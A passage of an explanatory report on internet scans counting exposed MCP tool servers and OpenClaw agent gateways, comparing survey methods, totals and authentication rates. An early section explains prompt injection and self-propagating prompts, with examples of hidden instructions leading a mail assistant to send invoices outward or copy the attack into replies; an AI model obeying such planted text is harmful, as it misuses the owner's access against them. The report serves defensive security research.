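# Internet-Wide Scans of Exposed Agent Gateways and Tool Servers

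## What agent gateways and tool servers are, and how they become publicly reachable

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions based on its input and carries them out through tools, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or running a command. A tool server provides these tools, and an agent gateway is the long-running process that connects the agent to its message channels, tools and owner. Both are ordinary network programs, so a stranger can find an open one much as people have long found open databases and webcams.

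Since 2025, security companies and academics have searched for publicly reachable agent gateways and tool servers. Censys, a company that continually scans the public internet, counted 12,520 tool-server services as of 28 April 2026 (*MCP Servers on the Internet*) and 21,639 instances of OpenClaw, a popular gateway, as of 31 January 2026 (*OpenClaw in the Wild*). Whether such counts are relevant to the danger of malicious code or text spreading from agent to agent depends on how the software works and what "open" means in each case.

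### Prompt injection and self-propagating prompts

A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions into something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a tool description, and the model acts on them as if they came from its owner. For example, a mail assistant summarising an inbox might read a message containing hidden instructions to send the latest invoices to an outside address. If the model follows them, the attacker has used the assistant's access to the mailbox without logging in to anything.

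A self-propagating prompt is text that leads an agent to act on it and pass it on to other agents. For example, a message might contain hidden instructions for an AI assistant to copy the whole message into its replies, which would send the attack to every correspondent with a similar assistant. The prompt spreads like a computer worm, but it arrives through a channel the agent already reads, so the agent's machine doesn't have to accept connections from the internet. A scanning worm, a self-copying program that probes network addresses for new victims, can only infect machines that respond to it.

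### The Model Context Protocol

Most tool servers targeted by scans use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 so that any agent could use any tool server without custom code for each pair. The specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), defines three roles. The host is the application that contains the language model, such as a chat program or code editor. The client is a connector inside the host, and the server is a separate program that offers capabilities to the client.

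An MCP client and server can communicate over two standard transports, stdio and HTTP. With stdio, the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine, writes messages to its standard input and reads replies from its standard output. With HTTP, the server runs as an independent process at a web address, often one ending in /mcp, and can serve many clients. Stdio uses no network port, so internet scans count only HTTP servers and cannot detect those that run only as local subprocesses.

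The messages follow JSON-RPC, a simple format for asking another program to run a named function. Three of them matter for everything that follows:

- `initialize` opens the conversation. The client sends its protocol version and capabilities, and the server replies with its own. This exchange is the handshake.
- `tools/list` asks for the server's tools. The reply contains a name, a description and the expected arguments for each one, which the model needs in order to choose among them.
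- `tools/call` runs a tool. A client might call `get_weather` with the location "Seattle, WA", or `execute_sql` with a database query.

Besides tools, a server can offer resources (data a client can read, such as a file or a configuration record) and prompts (templates for instructing the model). Tools are the main concern because they carry out actions, and the protocol doesn't limit what those actions can be. A tool can look up the weather or give the caller a command line.

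The protocol's 28 July 2026 revision removed the `initialize` handshake (Model Context Protocol, 2026, changelog). Each request now carries its own version and client details, and servers must support a new request, `server/discover`, that returns their identity and capabilities. Older servers will still answer `initialize`, but a scanner that sends only that request will miss servers that support only the new revision.

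### OpenClaw and its control panel

OpenClaw is the agent gateway that made this kind of software widely known. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it as an open-source personal assistant named Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw by the end of that week. (Scans from those days search for the older names.)

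The gateway runs continuously on the owner's computer or on a rented server. The owner writes to the assistant through a messaging app, and the gateway passes the message to a language model. The gateway then carries out the steps the model chooses, using the services and devices the owner has connected, such as email, calendars, smart-home devices and food delivery. It stores the conversations on its own machine, along with the credentials for those services so that it doesn't have to ask for a password every time. Anyone who took control of the gateway would also gain the agent's access to those services.

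According to OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway serves everything on one port, 18789 by default. This includes the control panel, a web page through which the owner operates the agent. On an ordinary computer, the gateway listens only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which other machines cannot reach. For access from elsewhere, OpenClaw's *Remote access (SSH, tunnels, and tailnets)* recommends keeping the gateway on loopback and forwarding the port over SSH, the standard encrypted login to a remote machine. The owner can then open the panel on a laptop as if it were running there, and only the SSH login is exposed to the internet. Tailscale Serve provides similar access by sharing the gateway within a private network of the owner's devices.

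Authentication is a second line of defence. OpenClaw's *Web (Gateway)* describes it as required by default, and the setup program generates an access token even for a gateway on loopback. A publicly reachable panel can therefore still be protected. Censys reported that most of the panels it could load in January 2026 required a token to show anything useful.

### How a private service ends up public

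The simplest cause is the address on which a program listens. A program can accept connections on loopback alone or on all of the machine's network interfaces, written as 0.0.0.0. Listening on all interfaces often does little harm at home, because the router usually blocks connections from outside. On a rented cloud server with a public address, the same setting makes the service reachable from the internet unless a firewall blocks it. The first version of the MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), recommended that local servers listen only on 127.0.0.1. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) repeats the recommendation, but neither version includes a way to enforce it.

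Containers make the risky setting nearly unavoidable. A container is an isolated package in which a program runs with its own private network, and a program that listens only on the container's loopback address cannot be reached even from the host machine. So software for containers tends to listen on 0.0.0.0 and leave protection to whoever configures the machine. In one version of OpenClaw's documentation, loopback is always the default, but in another, a gateway that detects it is in a container listens on 0.0.0.0 if the owner has left the setting blank. An owner who moves from a laptop to a container on a cloud server may therefore switch from a private default to a public one without changing any settings.

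Hosting platforms add their own defaults. E2B, which rents out isolated machines for running agents, publishes instructions that start OpenClaw with `--bind lan`, which lets it accept connections from outside the machine. The instructions sensibly set a token as well, but the sample code uses the fixed string `my-gateway-token` if the user has not set one. Because that string is public, it keeps out little more than casual visitors.

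A reverse proxy, such as nginx, can also make a service public. It accepts traffic from the internet and forwards it to the service, which can then be reached publicly even if it listens only on loopback. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, every visitor's connection reaches the gateway from 127.0.0.1. OpenClaw automatically approves direct browser connections from the local machine, while other browsers generally need the owner's explicit approval. Software that checked only network addresses would therefore mistake a stranger behind the proxy for the owner, which is why the documentation calls for a "correctly configured trusted proxy".

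A tunnel can also make a service on a private machine public. A small program on the machine makes an outgoing connection to a company such as Cloudflare or Tailscale, which gives the service a public web address. The machine itself needs no open port. Who can connect depends on the type of tunnel. An SSH tunnel admits only people with a login, while Tailscale's Funnel feature admits everyone. Censys' MCP scan found a server named mac-bridge at a Tailscale address, apparently running on someone's personal laptop. It advertised tools for running a full command shell and reading the clipboard.

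Companies deliberately put some MCP servers on the internet so that customers' agents can use them. The hosting firm Manufact says in the July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that it hosts thousands. Servers on private addresses can also be reached from outside. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a malicious web page can get the owner's browser to send requests to a server on loopback, and MCP servers must check where requests originate to prevent it. Internet scans cannot find a machine that is vulnerable only in this way.

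### Authentication in the MCP specification

A public server is harmless to strangers if it turns them away, and here the protocol has left a good deal to the operator. The first release, Model Context Protocol (2024), dated 5 November 2024, had no authentication in its core at all. Clients and servers could agree on a scheme of their own. (The transport page of the same release did recommend "proper authentication for all connections", without defining any.)

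The 26 March 2025 revision of the MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1. OAuth is the standard behind "log in with Google" buttons. The user logs in at an authorization server, which issues an access token, and the client sends that token with every request. If a request lacks a valid token, a protected MCP server returns HTTP error 401, "Unauthorized".

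The specification was revised twice more that year. Under the March text, an MCP server could act as its own authorization server. Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, wrote that from the 18 June revision MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle logins, because a separate authorization server did both. Model Context Protocol (2025), the June text, also requires a server to accept only tokens issued for that server, so that a token stolen from one service cannot be used on another. The 25 November revision dealt with how a client identifies itself to an authorization server with which it has no prior relationship. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) prefers that the client publish a description of itself at a web address, and downgrades the older method, in which any client can register on the spot, from "should" to "may". The July 2026 revision deprecates the older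 method. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, described the July text as current in September 2026.

Authorization has been "OPTIONAL for MCP implementations" in every revision of the specification since March 2025, including the latest, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). An implementation that supports authorization and uses HTTP "should" follow the OAuth rules, and the strict requirements about tokens and login servers apply within that framework. In standards language, "should" allows departures for good reason, unlike "must". An HTTP server that never asks for a credential therefore departs from a recommendation but breaks no requirement.

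MCP lets HTTP servers run without authenticating their callers, and many open servers use that option. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, write that the March 2025 revision made OAuth 2.1 "the mandatory framework for HTTP-based authentication flows". That requirement applies, at most, to servers that have chosen to have such a flow, so a server does not violate the protocol merely by lacking one.

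### Four degrees of openness

"Open" and "unauthenticated" can each describe very different situations, because a server can require a credential when a client connects, lists the tools or calls one. We can distinguish four increasing degrees of exposure. A server is reachable if it responds to a client without credentials, listing if it shows that client its tools, callable if it runs them, and consequential if running them accesses or changes real data or systems.

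Zhou and colleagues found a server that met all four conditions. It belonged to a company's customer-management system, and its operators had meant it for internal use. It was reachable because it was on the public internet and completed the `initialize` handshake with outsiders. It was listing because `tools/list` needed no credential either, and callable because it ran queries for anyone who connected. It was consequential because those queries could return more than 5,000 internal records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the flaw, and it received an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

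Many reachable services give strangers little or no useful access. An MCP server may answer the first request with a 401 error, and an OpenClaw panel may show only a prompt for a token. A server may also list its tools freely but require a credential to call them. Others let anyone run their tools, but the tools return sample data. When Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of servers that exposed tools without authentication, most were tests or demonstrations.

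The tool list alone doesn't show which case applies. Censys found a server with the self-reported name "prod-corp-mcp-server" that listed a production database configuration and what looked like API keys for 18 hosts. Censys concluded that it was most likely a honeypot (a decoy set up to record who connects to it) or a fabricated test. Learning more would require calling the tools, which on someone else's system can change data, cost money or break the law. Censys did not call any tools in its scan.

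## How a scan turns internet addresses into a count

A scan starts from a list of addresses where a server might be, tests each one and counts those that pass. Every step can miss real servers or include false ones, and published totals differ partly because researchers made different choices at these steps.

### Gathering candidates

The most direct way to build the list is to try every address. IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing schemes, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough to make this practical. *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) describes a sweep on 3 June 2021 for 18 web applications, including Docker and Jupyter Notebook, that could let a stranger take over a machine if its owner had not set up authentication. The researchers skipped reserved blocks, which left about 3.5 billion addresses, and tried 12 ports on each. Using 64 rented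 machines, they finished in about 22 hours and found 165 million open ports. They then searched the replies for text patterns typical of the 18 applications, which narrowed the results to 2.5 million hosts. A separate test for each application found 4,221 hosts that a stranger could control.

This method works less well for MCP servers. The protocol has no port of its own, and a server answers only at a particular path on whichever port its owner chose, out of more than 65,000. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) report in *Censys* that the company's engine tries about 200 ports on every IPv4 address each day and about 300 on the main cloud networks, but needs nine months to scan all ports on every address. They estimate that at any given time Censys detects 97% of services on the 100 most popular ports and 62% of services on all ports. An MCP server on an unusual port is therefore more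 likely to be missing from the data.

Most researchers search the records of a scan engine, a company such as Censys, Shodan or FOFA that scans continuously, instead of running their own sweep. Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan for fingerprints such as the `mcp-session-id` header, hostnames related to MCP and protocol strings like `tools/list`, and excluded ordinary web pages. Knostic, a security company, wrote more than 100 Shodan filters. Some were very broad, such as one for uvicorn, a web server that many Python projects use, and the result was "a massive, noisy list of potential targets". For *It's 2 AM*, a study for the security company Bitsight, Cruz started with hundreds of millions of web endpoints and tested only those with "mcp" in the hostname or headers that suggested MCP.

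Hostnames can also come from certificate logs. An authority that issues a certificate for an https address normally records it in a public log, which anyone can search for names containing "mcp". In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) combined a log search with ten other sources: the package registries npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python), the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, three directories of MCP servers, and Censys, FOFA and Shodan.

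All these shortcuts are better at finding servers whose names or headers identify them. A product at mcp.example.com may appear in several sources, while a test server at a bare IP address with unremarkable headers may appear in none. The totals are therefore too low, and they probably miss accidental exposures more often than deliberate ones.

### From candidate to confirmed server

A fingerprint only suggests that a server uses MCP. Researchers confirm this by sending an `initialize` request and checking the reply. Zhou and colleagues had 28,715 candidates after removing repeats of the same address and port, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 confirmed servers and found one false positive, a service with a similar message format but no MCP tools.

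One error in 100 reviewed servers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%, or some 400 servers. The handshake may have excluded far more real servers than that. The review covered only servers that had passed, so it can't show how many of the 20,742 rejected candidates were real MCP servers that were slow, used a different path or refused an anonymous caller.

A scan can miss a server just because it requests the wrong path. Cruz tried `/mcp`, `/sse` and the root of each site. Knostic started at the root, then tried a longer list of paths that included `/api/mcp` and `/v1/messages`. Both scans would miss a server at a path its developer had made up.

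Researchers also disagree about which replies to accept. Padilla required an HTTP 200 status, meaning success, and a valid result that included the protocol version and capabilities. This excludes any server that requires a credential to connect, because it returns an error. Censys acknowledges a similar limit in its scanner, which could not have listed the tools of servers that properly used MCP's OAuth scheme. More than half of the servers that Zhou and colleagues confirmed had some form of authentication, so the team must have used a looser rule or found many servers that ask for credentials only after the handshake. Excluding servers that require a credential to connect affects percentages as well as totals, because nearly all the servers left in the count will look open.

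Probes that rely on `initialize` also miss servers that support only the July 2026 revision, because those servers reject the request with an error. The undercount should be small at first. According to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, the official TypeScript library serves old and new clients from the same entry points, and a server that supports both still answers the old handshake. The undercount will grow as developers drop support for older clients. Scanners can avoid much of it by reading the error message, which should name the versions the server supports, or by trying a new-style request first, as Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) advises for clients that need to reach both kinds of server.

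### What counts as one server

Censys counted 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 addresses in April 2026. About a fifth of those addresses hosted two or more services, and one hosted 177, apparently because it was a proxy in front of many separate servers. One machine in Hong Kong ran three penetration-testing servers on ports 8000, 8001 and 8002, which count as three services at one address, presumably with one operator.

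Counting addresses would cut the Censys total by 30%, and counting operators would probably cut it further. In the same data, 5,336 services offered exactly the same tools as at least one other service. Some of these must be run by unrelated people using the same software, but 319 were regional copies of the "Civic Agent Network", each named after a local area.

Removing duplicates by address and port can still leave one deployment counted several times. Zhou and colleagues removed such duplicates first, then examined 1,118 servers that let clients register automatically for OAuth. They discarded 387 (35%) as redundant, for example because a domain name and an address led to the same place or because one deployment ran as several instances. If that share held for all 7,973 servers, there would be about 5,200 separate deployments. This estimate is rough because servers with OAuth may be more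 likely than hobby projects to run as several copies.

Content delivery networks, whose front-end machines answer for many customers' sites, can make the count too low or too high. Many MCP servers may sit behind one front-end machine, so counting addresses undercounts them. One server may also answer through many of these machines, in which case counting address-and-port pairs counts it more than once. Censys once filed each website under every combination of address, port and name, and Durumeric and colleagues report that cloud services and delivery networks made those records grow without end. Censys switched to filing websites by name in 2024.

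Padilla counted servers by web address, after removing trivial differences in how the addresses were written. Four runs in July 2026 produced 972 confirmed observations but only 640 distinct servers, so adding up the runs would have inflated the total by about half.

### Hidden servers

A machine that hosts several sites often uses the hostname in a request to select the right one. Censys found that 4,823 of the MCP services it counted, or 38.5%, needed the hostname, so a scan using only IP addresses would have missed them. The true share is probably higher, because Censys can test only the hostnames it has learned from certificate logs, redirects and records of domain lookups.

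Internet scans miss servers on private networks, so an accurate count of publicly reachable servers is still a poor estimate of how many servers people run. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* uses data from inside cloud environments, the machines and accounts that organisations rent. It found MCP in 80% of these environments, and at least one exposed server in about one in six of those with MCP. These figures count environments, so one with 50 exposed servers counts the same as one with a single exposed server.

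IPv6, the newer addressing scheme, has 2^128 addresses, too many to try one by one. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, chose promising blocks from public routing data and abandoned any block that produced no replies for two minutes. They found 281.9 million devices, mainly routers and home gateways. They then searched these for exposed programs that run language models, counting a device only if it had an open port, sent a characteristic reply and then returned details of its models. Only one device, running a program called Ollama, met all three conditions. The researchers warn that this doesn't show such exposures are rare, because routers seldom host that kind of software.

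Censys doesn't sweep all of IPv6 either, and mostly tests addresses it finds through hostnames. The resulting undercount may be modest, since Durumeric and colleagues write that most IPv6 services can also be reached over IPv4. They are describing services in general, though, not MCP servers.

A new probe also undercounts because it has not yet reached every address. Censys began collecting MCP data on 24 April 2026 and had found 12,520 services by 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Some of that increase may be new servers, but a rise of two-thirds in eight days is probably due more to the scanner covering more of the internet.

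### Decoys and dead records

Decoys inflate the count. Cruz found more than 1,100 hosts that answered a request to `/sse` much as an MCP server would. Those Cruz sampled all returned the same session identifier, had hundreds of open ports and sent no valid data when Cruz tried to complete the handshake. Cruz found roughly 1,000 real servers that listed their tools without requiring a credential, so a scan that accepted the first reply would have more than doubled its total.

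Large sweeps have the same problem on a bigger scale. Karl and colleagues excluded 3 million hosts that seemed to have every port open, after checking some of them and finding none of the expected applications. Such hosts are a tiny minority, but each one answers on every port, so their responses can outnumber those from genuine services in a scan of all ports.

A better decoy completes the handshake, as the likely honeypot "prod-corp-mcp-server" did in the Censys scan. Censys doubted it because its data didn't look legitimate. It appeared on 18 hosts, which hardly changes the total of 12,520. But a decoy with more believable data would be difficult to tell from a real server without calling its tools, and perhaps even after calling them. The false-positive check by Zhou and colleagues may not catch such a decoy either, since it does use MCP.

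Scan engines also keep records of services that have gone offline. Durumeric and colleagues took 10,000 random addresses, looked them up in five engines and checked whether the listed services still responded. The share still live was 92% for Censys, 68% for Shodan, 49% for Netlas, 20% for FOFA and 10% for ZoomEye. More than a third of the records from FOFA and Netlas were duplicates. FOFA advertised 3.1 billion services, but after correcting for offline services and duplicates, the estimate was 403 million, or 13% of the advertised number.

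The researchers work for Censys, so their ranking of its competitors deserves some caution, and the test covered every kind of service. Still, a raw count of search results from one of these engines may be several times too high. A fresh handshake removes the dead entries, which probably explains a good part of the drop from 28,715 to 7,973 in the study by Zhou and colleagues, who relied partly on FOFA.

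### Why Censys and Wiz disagree about protocol versions

Censys reported that 89.4% of the MCP services it found used protocol version 2025-03-26 and 8.3% used the original version, 2024-11-05. Wiz reported that nearly all the exposed servers it found used 2024-11-05, and took this as a sign that their operators had not kept up with the protocol's security features. The two findings are unlikely to both be right if they describe the same population.

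The handshake may explain this. The client proposes a version in its `initialize` request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025), a server that supports the proposed version must reply with that version. Otherwise it replies with another, preferably the latest it supports. A server that supports both 2024-11-05 and 2025-03-26 will therefore report whichever one the scanner proposes.

The clash therefore probably arose because Censys and Wiz proposed different versions. This is an inference, since neither company states which version its probe sends, but some evidence supports it. The Bitsight probe, which Cruz published, proposes 2024-11-05, as does the example request in the specification. In April 2026, Censys described 2025-03-26 as the latest stable version, although two later revisions were already out, so a probe written at that time may well have proposed 2025-03-26.

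The two companies also studied different samples, which could explain some of the difference. But many of the servers Censys found also run on the big commercial clouds, and the gap between 8% and nearly all is probably too large for sampling alone to explain.

If the inference is right, the reported versions mostly reflect the scanners' own settings. The 8.3% of servers in the Censys data that replied with 2024-11-05 would be more informative, because they would be the ones that don't support the March 2025 revision. The finding by Wiz would not show that the servers it found were out of date, though they could still lack authentication, which Wiz tested separately. A scanner could check the inference by probing each server twice with different versions, or by proposing a version that doesn't exist. A server that follows the rule should answer a nonexistent version with the newest version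 it supports, although some may return an error.

### Two runs, three days apart

Padilla repeated the same pipeline four times in July 2026, which gives rare evidence of how stable such a count is. The first run was a trial with fewer sources.

| Date | Candidates | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 July | not recorded | 72 | – |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 | 4.0% |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 | 11.8% |
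| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 | 7.2% |

Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 271 passed again on 24 July and 193 did not, a three-day churn of 41.6%. The later run also confirmed 25 servers that had not passed on 21 July.

Ecologists estimate animal populations from two overlapping samples, using a method called capture-recapture. Suppose someone catches 100 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the next 100 fish caught have marks, the first catch was about a tenth of the population, so the pond holds about 1,000 fish. The estimate is the product of the two sample sizes divided by the overlap. For Padilla's runs, that gives 464 × 296 / 271, or about 507 servers. Censys had more than 21,000 in its data that May, about 40 times as many.

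The calculation fails because it requires two independent samples, and both runs used the same eleven sources. A server that appeared in none of them could not be detected on either day. Padilla also took at most 500 results per Censys query. At best, 507 estimates how many servers this pipeline could find, and the two runs together had already found 489.

The method also assumes that the population stays the same and that every server is equally easy to detect. Change in the population would make the estimate too high, since departing servers reduce the overlap and new arrivals make it a smaller share of the later list. Uneven detection makes the estimate too low, because the same easily found servers turn up in both lists. There is some sign of this in the data, where only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical (22%) were missing from the later run. Both effects are much smaller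 than that of using the same sources twice. It would be more useful to compare lists from different methods, such as a port sweep and a package registry.

Padilla attributes the churn to short-lived deployments, such as previews, automated tests and developers' laptops going online and offline. That is plausible for many of the 193. But between 18 and 21 July, the number of confirmed servers more than tripled while the number of candidates grew by only 13%. So many servers are unlikely to have appeared in three days, so the pipeline's success rate probably rose for reasons unrelated to the servers. A similar fall in that rate may explain some of the drop on 24 July.

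The overall total supports the same conclusion. Padilla found 640 distinct servers, 489 of them in the last two runs. The other 151 appeared only in the first two runs. Since the first run found 72 servers, at least 79 of the 140 confirmed on 18 July did not reappear in either later run. More than half were therefore missing while the number found per run was tripling. Either servers were appearing and disappearing very quickly, or the probe was missing many live ones.

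A single failed probe doesn't show why it failed. The server might have been restarting, or it might have taken longer than the 10 seconds allowed for a connection. A network fault could have blocked the route from the scanner, or the host might have blocked the scanner. The owner might also have moved the server to another address or started requiring a credential. Requiring a credential would improve security, but it would look exactly like a disappearance under Padilla's rule.

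For this reason, Censys doesn't remove a service after one failure. According to Durumeric and colleagues, the engine retries from other locations over the next 24 hours and deletes the record only after 72 hours. It keeps rechecking deleted services for up to 60 days in case they return. A server that failed once on 24 July would have stayed in the Censys data until 27 July.

Karl and colleagues also tested each of their 4,221 open hosts every three hours for four weeks. By the end, 1,823 had become unreachable, 139 were still online but no longer open, and more than half were unchanged.

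## Surveys of MCP servers: how many answer and how many ask for credentials

In July 2025, eight months after Anthropic released MCP, two security companies published counts of the MCP servers they had found on the public internet. Knostic found 1,862 and Trend Micro found 492. Later surveys reported totals from 640 to more than 21,000, with the lowest and highest measured less than three months apart.

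### The totals

Knostic searched Shodan's records for likely MCP servers. Goldberg reports in *Exposing the Unseen* that 1,862 servers answered an MCP handshake sent without a credential. The team then sent a `tools/list` request to a sample of 119 of them, and all listed their tools. Many servers were unstable and buggy. Goldberg thought the total was low and concluded that the technology was still in early adoption.

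Trend Micro used a narrower definition. Its *Update on Exposed MCP Servers*, published under its newer TrendAI brand, describes the 492 servers as having neither client authentication nor traffic encryption. Read literally, this excludes any open server at an https address. A second scan "a few months later" found 1,467 servers, of which 1,227 (84%) used SSE, the protocol's original way of communicating over HTTP, which the March 2025 revision replaced.

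Cruz's study for Bitsight came next, with a total of roughly 1,000 servers. SiliconANGLE covered it on 11 December 2025 in *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear*.

The much larger totals came in spring 2026, first from Censys and then from Zhou and colleagues, whose total includes servers that require a login. Some of Zhou and colleagues' data may be much older than their paper, because the vulnerability record for the customer-management server they reported has a 2025 number.

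A smaller survey followed in June and took less than a day. GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* reports that the company's staff, while setting up their own MCP servers, noticed that one common way of launching them produces a recognisable pair of headers, one naming the uvicorn web server and the other carrying an MCP session identifier. They searched for this pair in the scan engine Modat and found about 8,400 hosts. They then tried nearly 62,000 combinations of host, port and path with a script written by an AI coding assistant, and found 2,305 open servers, or 2,045 after removing duplicates.

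The table also includes the four runs by Padilla in July 2026.

| Survey | Date | What it counted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldberg (Knostic) | July 2025 | Servers that answered an anonymous handshake | 1,862 |
| TrendAI | July 2025 | Servers without authentication or encryption | 492 |
| TrendAI | "A few months later" | Exposed servers in a second scan | 1,467 |
| Cruz (Bitsight) | December 2025 | Servers that listed their tools to a stranger | About 1,000 |
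| Censys | 28 April 2026 | Services that completed the handshake | 12,520 |
| Censys | 6 May 2026 | The same, eight days later | Over 21,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | Address-and-port pairs with a valid handshake reply, including those with logins | 7,973 |
| GuidePoint Security | June 2026 | Open servers running on uvicorn | 2,045 |
| Padilla | July 2026 | Distinct web addresses confirmed in any of four runs | 640 |

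### Growth or better probing

MCP has spread since mid-2025, but these totals don't reliably show how fast. If they were comparable, the number of open servers would have fallen by almost half between Knostic's count in July 2025 and Bitsight's in December. Differences in method alone could produce most of the apparent rise, because the largest total from 2026 is 33 times the smallest, while the latest Censys count is 43 times Trend Micro's first.

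The comparison is fairer if we count only servers that listed their tools without asking for credentials. Zhou and colleagues found 3,233 of these. Knostic, Bitsight and GuidePoint Security each found between about 1,000 and 2,000, with no clear trend over eleven months. Censys found 11,379, so it accounts for almost all of the jump in 2026. Censys probes its own map of the internet, while the others tested shorter lists of likely candidates.

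The timing of the rise in the Censys count also suggests that the scanner was still finding existing servers after collection began on 24 April. Padilla cites a 1 May Censys search that returned about 21,000 results. If that search counted the same thing as the company's own figures, the total rose by two-thirds in three days and then barely changed for the next five. New deployments would be unlikely to rise so sharply and then nearly stop.

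Trend Micro's two scans are the best evidence of real growth, since the same company ran both. The number of servers tripled between them, but the company doesn't give the date of the second scan, so the growth rate is uncertain. If the number tripled every five months from July 2025, it would have reached about 4,400 by early May 2026, only a fifth of the Censys total. If it tripled every three months, it would have reached about 19,000, and growth could explain nearly all of the difference between Trend Micro's first count and the Censys total.

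The slower rate seems more likely. At the faster rate, the roughly 1,000 servers Bitsight found in December would have grown to about 9,000 by June, but GuidePoint Security found 2,045 that month. This is weak evidence, because GuidePoint looked for only one kind of server. The Trend Micro scans may also have missed much of the growth if they were better at detecting the old SSE transport, which new servers have less reason to use.

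Censys has tracked other AI software for longer. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found about 164,000 internet-facing systems running 44 AI-related products in October 2025 and nearly 268,000 in July 2026, an increase of 63%. An earlier preview from Censys (2026) gave higher totals, 183,000 and 294,000 addresses for 43 tools, but almost the same growth.

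That rate can't be applied directly to MCP servers. The July total included nearly 114,000 installations of n8n, a program for automating workflows. If the total also included MCP servers, they would have added to the increase simply because Censys couldn't detect them in October.

The number of reachable MCP servers has probably grown several-fold since mid-2025, and Censys's wider coverage probably explains much of the remaining difference.

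### Why the share without credentials runs from 23% to 100%

Survey results differ even more on how many servers ask for a credential. The newest figure is from an engineer's blog post, *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), which reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication, based on data from a directory called AllMCPs. The table lists this and the other published shares, along with one calculated from the Censys data.

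| Survey | Share | Out of | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldberg (Knostic) | 119 of 119 (100%) | A sample of servers that had accepted an anonymous handshake | Lists tools without a credential |
| Padilla | 380 of 414 (91.8%) | Servers audited over four runs | Doesn't use OAuth |
| Censys | 11,379 of 12,520 (90.9%) | Services that completed an anonymous handshake | Lists at least one tool without a credential |
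| Wiz | About 70% | Exposed servers in the cloud environments Wiz can see | Lists all its tools without a credential |
| Aleinikov | 53% | Remote servers in a directory | Has no authentication |
| Zhou and colleagues | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.55%) | Servers with a valid handshake reply, including those with logins | Exposes its tools without authentication |
| Padilla | 106 of 464 (22.8%) | Servers confirmed on 21 July | Exposes tools that need no credential when called directly |

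Knostic's 100% largely reflects how the company chose its servers, since the anonymous handshake had already excluded any that require a credential to connect. The result does show that servers accepting anonymous connections rarely require a credential before listing their tools. If the sample was random, at most about 2.5% of the 1,862 servers would require one at that step.

In the Censys data, more than 90% of the services that completed the handshake listed at least one tool. The other 1,141 advertised nothing, perhaps because they required a login first or had nothing to offer.

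Goldberg's claim that "None of the servers were secure" goes beyond what a `tools/list` reply can show, because a server may answer that request and still reject anonymous tool calls. Some servers are also public on purpose. Cruz found a few that only let AI applications read a product's public documentation.

Padilla's 91.8% is the share of audited servers without OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key. Padilla notes this distinction beside the table of results, but elsewhere in the paper calls the same 91.8% the rate of "unauthenticated servers". In the 21 July run, 106 of the 464 confirmed servers exposed tools without requiring any credential. The paper doesn't give this number for any other run.

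Zhou and colleagues recorded each kind of authentication separately, so we can calculate both of Padilla's measures from their data. They found 2,428 servers with OAuth (30.45%) and 2,312 with a fixed token or API key (29%). The share without OAuth is therefore 69.5%, lower than Padilla's 91.8%, but the share without any credential is 40.55%, higher than Padilla's 22.8%.

Padilla's two percentages come from different sets of servers, and the 106 refers to calling tools, which a server may restrict more tightly than listing them. If both percentages described the same servers, about 69% would have to use tokens, keys or some other scheme besides OAuth, more than double the share with tokens or keys in the other study. Part of that difference might be real, because Padilla relied heavily on directories and package registries, where companies advertise servers to customers who already have an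 API key. Padilla also found that fixed tokens were often predictable or empty, and a server with an empty token is effectively open.

The 70% from Wiz describes a different population. Wiz looks at organisations' cloud accounts from the inside, so it can probably identify an exposed MCP server even if that server rejects requests without credentials. Its denominator is therefore broader than those of Knostic and Censys, but includes only organisations whose cloud accounts Wiz can see, which probably leaves out many hobbyists.

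Zhou and colleagues' figure of 41% without authentication is the closest to a general answer, because they counted servers with and without logins across the public internet. Their handshake test may have excluded some servers that require a login. If all 20,742 rejected candidates were MCP servers that refused anonymous connections, the share without authentication would fall to 11%. The true share is probably much nearer 41%, since many of the rejected candidates were likely dead records from FOFA.

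There is also a small error in the other direction. The researchers manually checked the 1,118 OAuth servers that seemed to let clients register automatically and found that 32 required no authentication.

Servers that require a login can also be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested the login process on 119 of the OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of the servers tested. In one attack the researchers considered, someone tricks a user into opening a crafted login link. If the server doesn't properly check where to send the user afterwards, the attacker can receive the code that grants access to the user's account.

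The researchers could test only servers that let an outsider register and log in, so the 119 were not a random sample of OAuth servers. Strict company access controls ruled out 316 others, which may well be better protected.

### What the servers offer

Censys sorted the services into categories by matching their tool names against a large set of text patterns. A service could fall into more than one category.

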